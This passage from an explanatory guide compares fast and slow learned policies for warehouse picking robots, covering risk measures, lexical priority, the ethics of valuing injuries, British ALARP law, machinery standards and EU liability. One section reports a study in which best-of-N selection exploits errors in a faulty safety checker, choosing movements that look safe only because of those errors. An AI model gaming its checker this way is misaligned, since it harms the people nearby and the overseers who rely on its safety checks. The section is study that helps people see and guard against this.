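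A chance constraint also treats a shift with one minor violation the same as a shift with several serious ones. The company could apply the constraint only to serious violations. The fast policy had two of these, which gives an estimated chance of about 1.6% per robot per shift.

### Value at risk and conditional value at risk

Financial firms use tail measures to describe how bad their worst days could be, and researchers have adapted them for robots. *Value at risk* is the level of harm that a policy exceeds with no more than a stated probability ε:

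VaR = the smallest η for which P(C > η) ≤ ε

Here C is the harm in one shift. With ε = 1%, the result is the 99% value at risk. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) shows that limiting value at risk is the same as imposing a chance constraint, so keeping the 99% value at risk at or below some level means requiring that harm exceed that level in at most 1% of shifts.

Value at risk fails badly for rare injuries. The fast policy would cause 0.8 serious injuries a year over the fleet's 50,000 robot shifts, or 1.6 per 100,000 shifts. More than 99% of shifts would have no serious injury, so the 99% value at risk per shift, counted in serious injuries, is zero. It would still be zero if the injuries were 600 times as common.

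*Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) is the average harm in the worst 1% of shifts, so it includes all harm beyond the cutoff. For the faster policy, about 0.16% of those shifts contain a serious injury, which gives a CVaR of 0.0016 × $1.5 million = $2,400 per shift. The upper limit for the slow policy is $1,800.

The fast policy's expected cost of injuries is $24 a shift, exactly a hundredth of its CVaR. *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]* (2026) interprets a 99% CVaR as the expected harm under the most pessimistic forecast in which no outcome is more than 100 times as likely as in the original forecast, which explains the factor of 100. This protection is useful if the company distrusts its figure of 1 injury per 2,000 violations. But when injuries are this rare, CVaR ranks the two policies in the same order as expected harm, and the factor of 100 comes entirely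 from the choice of 99%.

CVaR is more informative when applied to something the test measured directly. The arm and gripper violations had severity scores (the robot's speed divided by the permitted contact speed) of about 1.1, 5 and 9. The test covered 125 shifts of 8 hours, so the worst 1% is 1.25 shifts. If each violation fell in a different shift, the 99% value at risk is 5 and the CVaR is (9 + 0.25 × 5) ÷ 1.25 = 8.2. If the arm had crossed at head height twice as fast, value at risk would have stayed at 5 and CVaR would have risen to 15.4. Both figures depend on only two events, so they are rough.

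Value at risk is also not subadditive, a flaw that *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) describes in general terms. Under a sensible, subadditive measure, the risk of two things together is never more than the sum of their separate risks. Under the fast policy, one robot has a 0.8% chance of causing a serious injury in a year, so its 99% value at risk is zero. Two robots have a 1.6% chance, so their combined value at risk is $1.5 million. A company that used value at risk to approve robots one at a time would see no risk in any of them. CVaR is subadditive. It is about $1.2 million for one robot and a little over $1.5 million for two, which is less than the separate risks' sum of about $2.4 million.

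*Risk-Averse Model Uncertainty for Distributionally Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) lists six conditions that Majumdar and Pavone proposed for risk measures in robotics. Under one of them, if two losses always rise and fall together, their combined risk must equal the sum of their separate risks, with no reduction for spreading the risk. This condition matters especially for a fleet, because a hundred robots running the same policy may all fail in the same bad light.

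### Strict priority for safety

Under strict priority, the company compares policies on safety first and uses speed only to break ties. The slow policy had no violations and the fast one had four, so the slow policy wins, even if each pick is worth $1,000. Philosophers call this rule lexical priority, and engineers call it lexicographic ordering. Both names refer to alphabetical order, in which the second letter matters only when the first letters match.

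Robots already use such orderings to choose their movements. Jia and How (2026), in *Steering Generative Robot Policies with Lexicographic Preferences*, simulated a delivery robot that should keep off lawns, except where that would mean climbing a kerb too high for it. A weighted sum sets what they call a finite exchange rate between the two, so the penalty for crossing enough lawn can exceed the penalty for climbing the kerb. This can make the robot choose the kerb on a long route, even if the same weights worked on a short one.

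Over 60 trips, the robot with ordered priorities got stuck at impassable steps twice on average, compared with six to eight times for robots with tuned weights. It also drove 2.6 m per trip on grass, while the others drove more than 6 m, but its trips were about 9 m longer. On tasks with a robot arm, where the costs varied less, a well-tuned weighted sum did equally well. These experiments gave top priority to what the robot could physically do, and none of them concerned injuries to people.

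*LexiSafe* (2026) ranks avoiding crashes above keeping to the speed limit, and both above reward. When a policy was instead trained on a weighted sum with a small weight on crashes, it often broke the crash constraint to get more reward.

Applied literally, strict priority forbids operating the robot at all, because the slow policy's true violation rate is almost certainly above zero, while a robot that stays switched off cannot drive into anyone. In *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* (2010), the philosopher Michael Huemer argues that every strict priority faces this difficulty once outcomes are uncertain, and he considers three possible responses.

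If any chance of the forbidden harm rules out an action, almost nothing is allowed. Huemer's example is a criminal court, which could never convict anyone because any defendant might be innocent. If the harm rules out an action only when it is certain, the priority almost never applies, because hardly anything is certain. A third rule permits actions whose risk is below some threshold, but two actions can each fall below the threshold while their combined risk exceeds it. A limit of 5% per shift would allow each of the 100 robots to run the fast policy, although the fleet would have a 96% chance of a violation.

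The company can partly answer Huemer's objection by setting the threshold for the whole fleet over its planned life, so that it can't split the risk into pieces that are each acceptable. It would still have to decide whether to count its other warehouses, and a competitor's. Chad Lee-Stronach defends strict priority in *Moral priorities under risk* (2020), arguing that it can give satisfactory guidance in risky situations.

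In practice, engineers add a tolerance. Jia and How keep every candidate movement whose cost is within a small margin of the best, then compare those on the next priority. The company could treat two policies as equally safe if their violation rates differ by less than, say, 0.1 per 1,000 hours. A test's failure to find a clear difference is not a good reason to treat them as equal. The evidence that the fast policy is less safe falls slightly short of the usual 5% standard, so under that rule the company would call the two policies tied on safety and choose the faster one. It would also choose the faster policy more often if it did less testing.

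### Safety-first selection with a faulty checker

A safety-first rule works only as well as the predictions it uses. Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking…*, tested this in simulation with a robot arm that worked among obstacles and human hands. At each decision, the robot's policy proposed up to 75 short movements. A checking program predicted the result of each and scored it separately for safety and progress on the task. The robot then made the movement with the best total, with both scores weighted equally.

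The researchers deliberately introduced errors into the checker. In one version, the object positions it used were wrong, typically by about 10 cm in each direction. In two others, it predicted that the arm would respond too weakly or too strongly to commands. With an accurate checker, raising the number of candidates from 1 to 75 cut the share of runs with a violation from 10.3% to 4.5%. With the faulty checkers, the share fell only to 9.1%.

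Khattar and colleagues distinguish two ways the robot can choose an unsafe movement. The checker may predict the violation but the progress score outweighs it, or the checker may miss the violation. Safety-first selection discards every movement with a predicted violation and then takes the remaining one with the most progress, so it eliminates only the violations the checker predicts.

To count the unsafe movements that the checker missed, they applied safety-first selection to saved decisions from the runs with position errors, using the first 5 candidates, then the first 10, and so on up to 75. It never chose a movement that the checker had flagged, but the number of decisions in which it chose an unsafe movement that the checker had missed rose from 95 with 5 candidates to 161 with 75. A larger set of candidates is more likely to include one that makes fast progress and looks safe only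 because of an error.

The comparison is limited because Khattar and colleagues replayed decisions from runs that had used weighted selection, so they don't know what situations a robot would have got into with safety-first selection. With 5 candidates, they also left out 268 decisions in which no movement looked safe, and they didn't test whether stopping would have been safe. With 75 candidates, they included every decision, so some of the rise from 95 to 161 may come from these difficult cases. The experiment also used only one policy and no real robot.

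Weighted selection also had problems. When the researchers fitted the weights to get the best results under position errors, the safety weight was zero. The share of runs with a violation rose from 8.5% to 9.2%, and the share completed safely rose from 45.5% to 47.7%. They fitted and tested those weights on the same tasks.

Safety-first selection is still the better default because it prevents the robot from making movements known to be unsafe. But a company that picks the fastest of many policies with clean test records can have the same problem as the robot.

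### Whether to put a price on injuries

The expected-value rule requires putting a price on injuries, and economists and philosophers have argued for decades about whether that is legitimate. Thomas Schelling made the classic case for it in his 1968 essay *The Life You Save May Be Your Own*. A safety measure slightly reduces the risk to many people, and Schelling proposed valuing it by what those people would pay for the reduction, rather than asking anyone to put a price on their own life. W. Kip Viscusi and other economists have since estimated such values from the extra wages that dangerous jobs pay, and many governments use similar figures.

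Supporters also argue that a company puts a price on preventing injuries even if it refuses to name one. If it gives up $400,000 a year to prevent 0.8 serious injuries, it is paying $500,000 for each. If it has also turned down better lighting at the loading dock that would prevent a serious injury for $100,000, it could protect more people by spending the money differently. Tammy Tengs and John Graham estimated in 1996 that the United States could save about 60,000 more lives a year by moving its safety spending to the most cost-effective measures. This argument works only if the company spends the $400,000 on safety instead of keeping it as profit.

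One objection is that workers who stay in a dangerous job may not have freely consented to its risks. In *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993), the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson denies that wages for dangerous work reveal what workers think their lives are worth. Many take such jobs because they have families to support and few alternatives. A picker who stays after the company speeds up the robots may be in the same position.

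In his 1978 paper *Trying to Value a Life*, John Broome criticized the method of valuing a life by the money people accept for a small risk of death. He argued that people accept the money only because nobody knows who will die. Anyone who knew they would be the victim would refuse any sum, and Broome sees no reason to put a lower value on a death because the victim is not yet known.

Other critics object that the workers bear the risk while others gain. In the example, 400 workers share 0.8 expected serious injuries a year, so each has about a 1 in 500 chance of one. At $1.5 million per injury, each worker's risk is valued at $3,000 a year. The extra picks are worth $1,000 per worker, and all of it goes to the company or its customers. An expected-value calculation adds up gains and losses no matter who receives them. Sven Ove Hansson, a Swedish philosopher, proposed a stricter test in 2003,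 under which exposing someone to a risk is acceptable only if it is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. The fast policy fails this test, but it might pass if the same robots spared the pickers enough heavy lifting to make their jobs safer overall.

Critics who go further and claim a right against any imposed risk face a difficulty much like Huemer's. Making toast carries a tiny risk of starting a fire that kills a neighbour, but *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition* acknowledges that the neighbour has no right to forbid it. A middle position rejects only some trade-offs. Seth Lazar and Chad Lee-Stronach begin *Axiological Absolutism and Risk* with the claim that saving one life matters more than sparing any number of people a mild headache. Someone who accepts that may still weigh serious injuries against deaths, or large economic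 losses against small risks.

The objections are convincing against using a price to justify a risk of any size to the workers whenever the picks are valuable enough. They are much less convincing against using a price to compare policies that are already within a defensible limit, or to check whether the company spends its safety budget well. The dispute matters little in practice for this company, because both sides would reject the fast policy on the best estimates. They would start to disagree if a pick were worth more than $0.30, because the extra picks would then be worth more than the $1.2 million a year at which the company values the injuries.

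### Matching the rule to the harm and the evidence

The company can use different rules for slight and serious violations. It can put a price on the slight ones, which at worst cause bruises and pain, and set a limit for the serious ones. If the limit is one serious injury in ten years, the slow policy needs another 5,000 hours of testing without a violation, which ten robots could complete in 500 hours each. The fast policy's violation rate would have to fall to about an eighth of its recorded level.

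| Worst plausible harm | Evidence | Suitable rule |
|---|---|---|
| Bruise or brief pain | Many recorded events | Expected value, with an explicit price per violation |
| Bruise or brief pain | Few events | Expected value at both ends of the range; if the verdict flips, test longer |
| Serious injury to one person | Rate and injury ratio both well measured | Limit derived from tolerable injuries, then expected value among the policies that pass |
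| Serious injury to one person | Few or no events | The same limit, applied to the upper end of the 95% range |
| Anything from a bruise to a death | Severity logged for many events | Limit on the rate, plus a limit on CVaR of the severity score |
| Deaths, or one fault that affects the whole fleet | Any | Strict priority with a stated tolerance, applied to the whole fleet over its life |

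## Check the risk against law and safety standards

The company can't rely only on its own decision rule, because the law and safety standards set their own tests. The test in British law is a comparison between the cost of a safety measure and the harm it prevents, weighted towards safety. The tests in machinery standards don't include production at all.

### The British limits on risk

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace-safety regulator, publishes figures for how much risk of death a job may carry. The approach comes from nuclear power. Sir Frank Layfield, who led the public inquiry into the Sizewell B power station, recommended in 1986 that HSE publish guidelines on tolerable risk. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) applies the idea to workplaces in general and divides risk into three regions:

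| Yearly risk of death to one person | Region | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for the public | Unacceptable | The company must reduce the risk or stop, whatever the benefits, except in rare cases |
| Between those limits and 1 in a million | Tolerable | The company must make the risk as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) |
| Below 1 in a million | Broadly acceptable | HSE usually asks for nothing more, unless a further measure is reasonably practicable |

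The fast policy would cause an expected 0.04 deaths a year among 400 workers, or 1 in 10,000 for each of them. That is in the tolerable region, so ALARP applies. Given the uncertainty in the violation rate alone, each worker's annual risk could range from about 1 in 36,000 to 1 in 3,900.

The slow policy's upper limit is about 1 in 13,000, so the policy may be in the same region. To show that it is broadly acceptable, the company would have to prove a rate below 1 violation per 25,000 hours, which takes 75,000 hours without a violation. HSE would give little weight to a clean record of 1,000 hours, because it does not treat a lack of evidence of risk as evidence that there is no risk.

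"Tolerable" is a low standard for a warehouse. HSE describes the figures as guidelines and says the upper limits "rarely bite", because most industries do much better. In 1999/2000, the yearly risk of death at work was 1 in 21,438 in construction and 1 in 388,565 in services. Under the fast policy, the robots alone would expose a warehouse worker to more than twice that construction risk. If customers walked the aisles and faced the same risk, the policy would be at the limit for the public.

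The figure of 1 in 10,000 is also an average. If 100 of the 400 workers do all the work in the aisles, each of them faces a risk of 1 in 2,500. The company should calculate the risk for the most exposed workers and compare that with the limit.

### Gross disproportion

The legal meaning of "reasonably practicable" comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a case about whether a mine owner should have secured the roof and sides of an underground road. Lord Justice Asquith held that the owner must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it. The owner may leave out a precaution only if the risk is insignificant compared with that sacrifice, which Asquith called a "gross disproportion". SHP's *Legislation and proportionality reckoning with risk* cautions that *Edwards* was a civil injury claim, decided long before the Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974.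 HSE still bases its approach on the case.

According to HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"*, the company must adopt a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit. A precaution can therefore be compulsory even if it costs more than the harm it prevents, which an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would not support.

No court has said what ratio of cost to safety benefit counts as grossly disproportionate, and HSE has no formula. Its nuclear inspectors start from a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high risks to the public. These are rules of thumb, and HSE expects a higher factor for a higher risk.

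In the example, the precaution is to keep the slow policy, which costs $400,000 a year in picks. With a factor of 3, the two tests give these results:

| Harm the slow policy avoids in a year | Cost ÷ harm avoided | Expected value favours | ALARP |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.2 million | 0.33 | Slow policy | Requires the slow policy |
| $300,000 | 1.33 | Fast policy | Requires the slow policy |
| $100,000 | 4 | Fast policy | May allow the fast policy |

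The first two rows correspond to the ends of the slow policy's range, 0 and 3 violations per 1,000 hours. In the second row, the $400,000 cost exceeds the $300,000 of harm avoided but is not grossly disproportionate to it. The ratio of cost to harm avoided exceeds 3 only when the harm avoided is less than about $133,000.

Even a ratio slightly above 3 would be weak evidence. According to HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist*, some inputs are uncertain by a factor of 3 or more, and a result that exceeds the limit by a smaller factor is not compelling unless the analyst has used the extreme values. The figure of 1 serious injury per 2,000 violations could easily be wrong by a factor of 3. To be confident, the company would need its best estimate of avoided harm to be below about $44,000.

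The company may count the lost picks as a cost, because HSE accepts continuing production losses from a measure that slows work down. But it may count only costs that it bears itself, so the robot maker can't count a loss that falls on its customer. The measure must also make the cost necessary, so if extra robots can make up the lost picks for less than $400,000, the company may count only that lower cost.

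A cost-benefit analysis alone also can't show that a risk is ALARP. HSE doesn't accept one as an argument against a statutory duty, or to justify an intolerable risk or poor engineering. A company has to start with recognised good practice, which can include ISO and IEC standards, and may depart from it only if its alternative is at least as effective. So the company has to meet the relevant robot standards before it compares the cost of the slow policy with the harm that policy avoids.

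### Official values of life

The result depends heavily on the value of an injury, which the example assumes to be $1.5 million, including deaths. Governments publish values for their own analyses. HSE's *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'* puts a fatal injury at work at £2,264,000 in 2025 prices, of which £1,694,000 is the human cost and the rest is financial, such as lost output. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) now values a statistical life at $14.2 million for 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012.

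Like the values Schelling proposed, both figures are prices for a small change in risk. HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026* (2026) warns that an analysis without the British value would treat safety as worth nothing.

At an illustrative rate of $1.35 to the pound, the British figure is about $3.1 million, so the American one is more than four times as high. They differ partly because American officials rely on wage studies like those described earlier, while the British figure was originally based on surveys of what people would pay for safer roads.

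The values for injuries differ even more. The American method values a serious injury at 10.5% of a death, or about $1.5 million. HSE's current figure for an injury that keeps someone off work for a week or more is £45,600, or about $62,000, but this average includes both sprains and crushed hands. HSE's older checklist valued a permanently incapacitating injury at 15.5% of a death, which would be about $474,000 today.

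The fast policy's 0.8 serious injuries a year consist of 0.04 deaths and 0.76 injuries that people survive. If the slow policy avoids all of them, the official values give:

| Values used | Harm avoided in a year | Cost ÷ harm avoided |
|---|---|---|
| US | $1.7 million | 0.24 |
| UK, with the older ratio for a permanent injury | $482,000 | 0.83 |
| UK, with the current average injury | $169,000 | 2.4 |

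The first row's values for the same injuries are ten times the last row's. With the last row's values, the fast policy has the higher expected value, but with a factor of 3 the company must still choose the slow one. The company should use the values for the country where the workers are, choose the injury category that fits crushed fingers and facial fractures, and show how the result changes under the other values.

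### Why machinery standards ignore throughput

Engineers who follow the machinery standards identify each safety function, an action the control system takes to protect people, such as stopping the arm when a scanner detects a hand. They then decide how reliable that function must be, without comparing injuries with output.

ISO 13849-1, the main standard for the safety-related parts of machine controls, has five performance levels, from a (lowest) to e. The required level depends on the same factors as the earlier hazard analysis (severity, exposure and the chance of avoiding the injury), not on the total number of picks. For the gripper near a worker's hand, the injury could be permanent and is hard to avoid, but exposure is rare if hands are on the shelf in only 1 of 1,000 picks. The required level is therefore d, but it would be e if hands were often on the shelf.

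At level d, the function fails dangerously once every 1 million to 10 million hours on average. Level 2 of the four safety integrity levels in IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronics, covers the same range for functions in frequent or continuous use. The fleet runs 400,000 hours a year, so level d allows at most 0.4 dangerous failures a year. Each failure would hurt someone only if a person was in the way before anyone noticed the fault.

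The scanner must meet the same reliability requirement at 50 picks an hour as at 60, so the engineers can't accept a less reliable one in exchange for more picks. If the faster robot needs more room to stop, they can enlarge the protective separation distance or slow the robot down near people.

If the company relied on a learned policy to keep people safe, the policy would have to be equally reliable, and neither candidate comes close. The fast policy had two serious violations in 1,000 hours, which is 2,000 times the highest rate that level d allows. The upper limit on the slow policy's violation rate is 3,000 times the level d maximum. Showing by testing alone that the slow policy meets level d would take 3 million hours without a violation, or seven and a half years of work by the whole fleet.

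More testing would not be enough to meet these standards, because their failure rates mainly concern hardware that wears out or breaks. For software, the standards rely on engineers to write down what the program must do, trace each requirement to the code, review the code and test it against the requirements. Engineers cannot trace a requirement such as "stop when a hand is on the shelf" to a line of code in a neural network, because the network's behaviour is spread over millions of numbers.

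The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 advises against using artificial intelligence to correct faults at safety integrity level 2 or above. Engineers can mathematically verify some very small neural networks over their whole range of inputs, but they can't do this for a policy that takes in camera images.

The company therefore needs a separate safety function with either policy, despite the slow policy's clean record. It should also repeat the ALARP calculation with the function in place. If the function prevented 90% of the fast policy's injuries, switching to the slow policy would avoid at most $120,000 of harm a year but cost $400,000, more than three times as much.

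### The tests for self-driving cars

Regulators and companies use two main tests for self-driving cars. The first is "absence of unreasonable risk", which is how ISO 26262, the standard for vehicle electronics, defines safety. Whether a risk is unreasonable depends on what society accepts in the circumstances, so a company has to argue that its cars are safe enough using several kinds of evidence. Waymo takes this approach in its release process, described earlier.

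The second test is whether the car is safer than a human driver. This test is easier to explain, and the public can check it against crash statistics, but an average can hide a shift of risk from one group to another. Suppose human drivers kill 80 vehicle occupants and 20 pedestrians over some distance, and self-driving cars kill 40 of each over the same distance. Total deaths fall from 100 to 80, but pedestrian deaths double.

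The result also depends on which human drivers the company uses for comparison. An average across all drivers includes people who are drunk or exhausted. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 is stricter, requiring self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

The fast policy would probably fail both tests. Picking by hand causes many strains but few deaths, and the robots' expected death rate of 1 in 10,000 is far above the rate in service jobs. The risk also looks unreasonable while the company has a slower policy ready and has not fixed the causes of two serious violations. The slow policy may pass, but 1,000 hours is too short to show that it is safer than a human picker.

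### European law in December 2026

In December 2026, the EU is partway through replacing its rules for machines and for defective products:

| Law | Date | Effect on the picking robot |
|---|---|---|
| Machinery Directive 2006/42/EC | Until 19 January 2027 | Current safety requirements for new machines |
| Machinery Regulation 2023/1230 | From 20 January 2027 | Replaces the directive and covers software and autonomous behaviour |
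| AI Act, high-risk requirements | Due by 2 August 2028 | Will reach machines through the Machinery Regulation |
| Product Liability Directive 2024/2853 | Products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026 | Liability for defective products, including software |

The AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems were originally going to apply to machines directly. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains that the Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, instead requires the European Commission to write those requirements into the Machinery Regulation. The change is meant to keep manufacturers from having to certify the same safety component under two laws.

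A commentary, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, lists the provisions the Commission has to carry over. They include the core requirements for high-risk systems and the articles on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents.

The delay gives the company more time to comply but does not exempt it. Under the Machinery Regulation, a manufacturer has to reduce risks through design first, then add protective devices, and only then rely on warnings. It must also have an outside body assess any safety component that uses machine learning and has "self-evolving" behaviour. It is debatable whether that phrase covers a network that stops learning before release. The company has a good reason to keep the learned policy out of the safety function, since it may then avoid that assessment.

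The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises manufacturers not to wait for the new harmonised standards. Until those appear, companies have to assess risks against current technical standards. They should also take account of the latest science and technology to limit their liability.

Retraining may have legal consequences too. Under the Omnibus text from the Council of the EU (2026), AI systems on the market before the AI Act's deadline don't have to meet the new requirements until their design changes significantly. If the Commission adopts a similar rule for machines, a company that retrains its robot's policy in 2029 may have to certify the robot again.

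Under the Product Liability Directive, an injured person has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The manufacturer therefore can't rely on the expense of a safer policy as a defence on its own. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and it presumes that the product was defective if the manufacturer refuses or if the product didn't meet mandatory safety requirements. The test log, which records four violations, would be an obvious document to request.

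### British and American duties

In Britain, the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 requires employers to protect workers so far as is reasonably practicable. A prosecuted employer has to prove that it could not reasonably have done more. The European Commission argued that this qualification broke EU law by limiting employers' responsibility too much, but the European Court of Justice dismissed the case in 2007.

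Some British duties are stricter than ALARP. The Provision and Use of Work Equipment Regulations 1998 require employers to keep people away from dangerous moving parts, or to stop those parts before anyone reaches them. The employer must choose the most protective type of measure that is "practicable", rather than "reasonably practicable", so cost matters much less. If the gripper counts as a dangerous part, the employer could not use a saving of $400,000 to justify letting it reach a worker's hand.

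American employers have a general duty under the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious injury. OSHA, the federal safety agency, has no standard specific to robots, so inspectors apply this duty and general rules on guarding machines. They have to show that the employer had a feasible way to reduce the hazard. The slow policy is an obvious candidate because the company has already built and tested it. The maximum fine for a wilful violation, set in January 2025, was $165,514, less than half of what the fast policy would earn in a year.

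Lawsuits can cost far more. Workers' compensation usually prevents employees from suing their own employer for negligence, but they can sue the company that made the robot. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand proposed that someone is negligent if the burden of a precaution is less than the probability of harm multiplied by its size. Under this test, with a burden of $400,000, releasing the fast policy would be negligent if the expected harm were $1.2 million but not if it were $300,000. British law would still require the slow policy in the second case.

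American juries rarely work through Hand's formula and more often decide whether the company was as careful as a reasonable person would be. When someone claims a product's design is defective, many states also expect the injured person to point to a reasonable alternative design, and the company's own slow policy would be a strong example.

### Written cost-benefit analyses in court

A company that applies ALARP or Hand's formula produces a document that weighs injuries against money, and American juries have sometimes punished companies severely after seeing one. The most famous such document is a 1973 Ford memo on fires from fuel that leaks when cars roll over. It valued 180 deaths at $200,000 each, 180 burn injuries at $67,000 each and 2,100 burned vehicles at $700 each, for a total of $49.5 million. Fixing 12.5 million vehicles at $11 each would have cost $137 million.

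The memo became notorious through the Ford Pinto, a small car whose fuel tank could rupture in a rear-end collision. But Gary Schwartz showed in *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991) that the memo covered rollovers across the American car fleet, not rear-end collisions in Pintos. In 1978, a California jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages to Richard Grimshaw, who had been badly burned in a Pinto at 13. The judge reduced the award to $3.5 million. Schwartz also showed that the jurors never saw the memo. They did hear that Ford had passed up cheap improvements to the car.

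A General Motors case is better evidence. In 1973 an engineer, Edward Ivey, multiplied 500 deaths a year in fuel fires by $200,000 and divided by 41 million cars to get about $2.40 per car. In 1999, Los Angeles jurors saw his memo in a case about six people badly burned in a Chevrolet Malibu fire. They awarded $4.8 billion in punitive damages, which the judge cut to $1.09 billion. We can't tell from one verdict how much the memo added, since the jurors also heard about the injuries and the cost of a safer design.

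In *Corporate Risk Analysis: A Reckless Act?* (2000), W. Kip Viscusi, the economist mentioned earlier, gave about 500 adults eligible for jury service descriptions of a company that had sold a dangerous car. They tended to punish the company more when it had carried out a careful cost-benefit analysis. They also awarded higher damages when the analysis used a higher value of life, perhaps because they started from that value and added to it. The participants read short scenarios individually, without a trial or jury discussion, so the size of the effect in court is uncertain.

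General Motors' later experience is a strong argument for keeping written safety records. In 2006, one of its engineers approved a stronger replacement for an ignition switch that could slip out of position and disable the airbags, but kept the old part number. For years afterward, investigators could not explain why older cars had the problem and newer ones did not. An internal inquiry in 2014 found that some employees took no notes at safety meetings because they believed the company's lawyers didn't want any. The company's compensation fund eventually accepted claims for 124 deaths.

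In *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions* (2015), Viscusi partly attributes the company's lack of systematic safety analysis to how courts had treated earlier analyses. He proposes that companies value lives more highly than they did in the 1970s and that the law protect companies when they analyse risks properly. American law offers no such general protection, so the danger he measured remains.

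The EU Machinery Regulation requires the picking robot's manufacturer to document its risk assessment, and British employers with five or more employees must record the significant findings of their own. The company should write down the limit on serious injuries that it set before considering the value of the picks, the official values it used and the safer alternatives it considered. A jury may still dislike the calculation, but the company will be able to show that the value of the picks did not determine how much risk it allowed.

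## Consider restricting the fast policy

The company can also combine the two policies. Most of the fast policy's extra picks come from hours when nobody is near the robot, while all its violations happen when somebody is. Restricting the fast policy only when people are nearby could therefore prevent most of the violations and keep most of the extra picks. Engineers can do this by dividing the floor into speed zones, adding a runtime monitor with a fallback, or filtering individual actions.

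### Speed zones

With speed zones, the robot runs the fast policy while the space around it is empty and switches to the slow policy when a person comes near. Suppose someone is near for 15% of a working day. The robot then averages 0.85 × 60 + 0.15 × 50 = 58.5 picks an hour, which keeps 85% of the fast policy's gain, or $340,000 a year. If the robot makes only 30 picks an hour under the slow policy when somebody is in the way, the average drops to 55.5.

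The zone has to be large enough for the robot to slow down in time. At 1.5 m/s, the example robot needs a protective separation distance of 2.58 m. Each extra 0.1 s spent detecting the person or switching policies adds 0.31 m, because the robot and the person can approach each other at 3.1 m/s. But people will be inside a larger zone more often. If the share of time with someone inside doubles to 30%, output drops to 57.

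To guarantee safety, the company must know the robot's stopping distance, how fast people can approach, and the largest error and delay in measuring where they are. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* assumes that no part of the body approaches faster than 1.6 m/s, so a worker who runs or flings out an arm breaks the assumption. Near a blind corner, the robot also has to behave as if someone were about to step out, which limits the example robot to 0.43 m/s at 1 m from the corner.

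Zanella and colleagues conclude that a robot that can't track people reliably must keep to fixed, conservative limits. For the arm in the example, that could mean 0.08 m/s, the speed limit for a clamped face.

*A General Safety Framework* also measured how much different rules slow a robot down. Six people did five tasks at a table, such as stacking blocks and driving screws, while a motion-capture system recorded them. The researchers replayed the recordings around a simulated arm working at the same table and compared its progress along its path with that of an arm that ignored the person. The last column below applies their results to the fast policy for the 15% of the time when someone is near.

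| Rule near people | Progress compared with full speed | Picks an hour in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Stop if anyone is within 1.17 m of the robot's base | 6.8% | 51.6 |
| Stay below 0.25 m/s | 38.5% | 54.5 |
| Track the whole body and stop at the last safe moment | 59.2% | 56.3 |
| Stay below 0.25 m/s if anyone is within 0.73 m of the base | 64.5% | 56.8 |
| Allow contact, but limit its energy (SARA shield) | 92.6% | 59.3 |

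On a real arm, the SARA shield achieved 93.7%, while stopping at the last safe moment, a dynamic form of separation monitoring, achieved 55.9%. The SARA shield did better because it checks whether a contact could clamp the person and allows more energy when it couldn't. The shield needs a map of every surface that could trap a body part, and it assumes that people don't move into the robot hard enough to hurt themselves. Clamping would be possible much more often for a robot reaching into steel shelves than it was for the test arm, so the company should plan on a rate closer to 56 picks an hour than 59.

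If a supplier claims that its system no longer trades speed for safety, the company should ask how often people were near the robot in the supplier's tests. Even under the rule that achieved 6.8%, a robot would keep 98% of its full output if people were near it only 2% of the time.

### When the person detector fails

Suppose the person detector misses 1 approach in 1,000, independently of the fast policy's own errors. The fast policy then commits a violation only if it errs during a missed approach, so its violation rate falls from 4 per 1,000 hours to 4 per million. Across the fleet, that is 1.6 violations a year instead of 1,600, and the expected cost of injuries drops from $1.2 million a year to $1,200.

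The slow policy's unknown violation rate now matters most, because that policy does nearly all the work near people. The rate could be as high as 3 per 1,000 hours, or 750 times the fast policy's new rate. The company should therefore spend its next test hours on the slow policy with people nearby. If people were near for 5% of the earlier test, the slow policy has only 50 hours of testing in that condition. The new tests should include handovers, because the slow policy has never taken control of an arm already moving at the fast policy's speed.

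The estimate of 4 per million hours is too low if the detector and the fast policy tend to fail in the same conditions. Suppose 1% of approaches happen in poor light, where the detector misses 1 in 10, and it misses none in good light. Its average miss rate is still 1 in 1,000. But if half of the fast policy's violations happen in poor light, the detector misses a tenth of those. The violation rate is then 200 per million hours, 50 times the first estimate, and the fleet has 80 violations a year.

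The average miss rate can't rule out the even worse possibility that the zones would have prevented none of the four violations. If people approach a robot ten times an hour, the detector misses ten approaches in 1,000 hours, and all four violations could have happened during those ten.

The company can calculate how much correlation it could accept. Giving up the zones would cost $340,000 a year. With a gross-disproportion factor of 3, the zones could be defensible only if the fast policy's remaining violations cause less than a third of that in harm, or about $113,000 a year. The zones must therefore prevent at least 91% of its violations, and in the poor-light example they prevent 95%.

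A second copy of the same detector would do little to reduce correlated failures. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) recommends redundancy from different algorithms or different kinds of sensor, which are less likely to fail for the same reason. If the fast policy relies on cameras, the detector could use a laser scanner, which supplies its own light. The engineers should also dim the lights and dirty the lenses, then count how often the policy and the detector fail at once.

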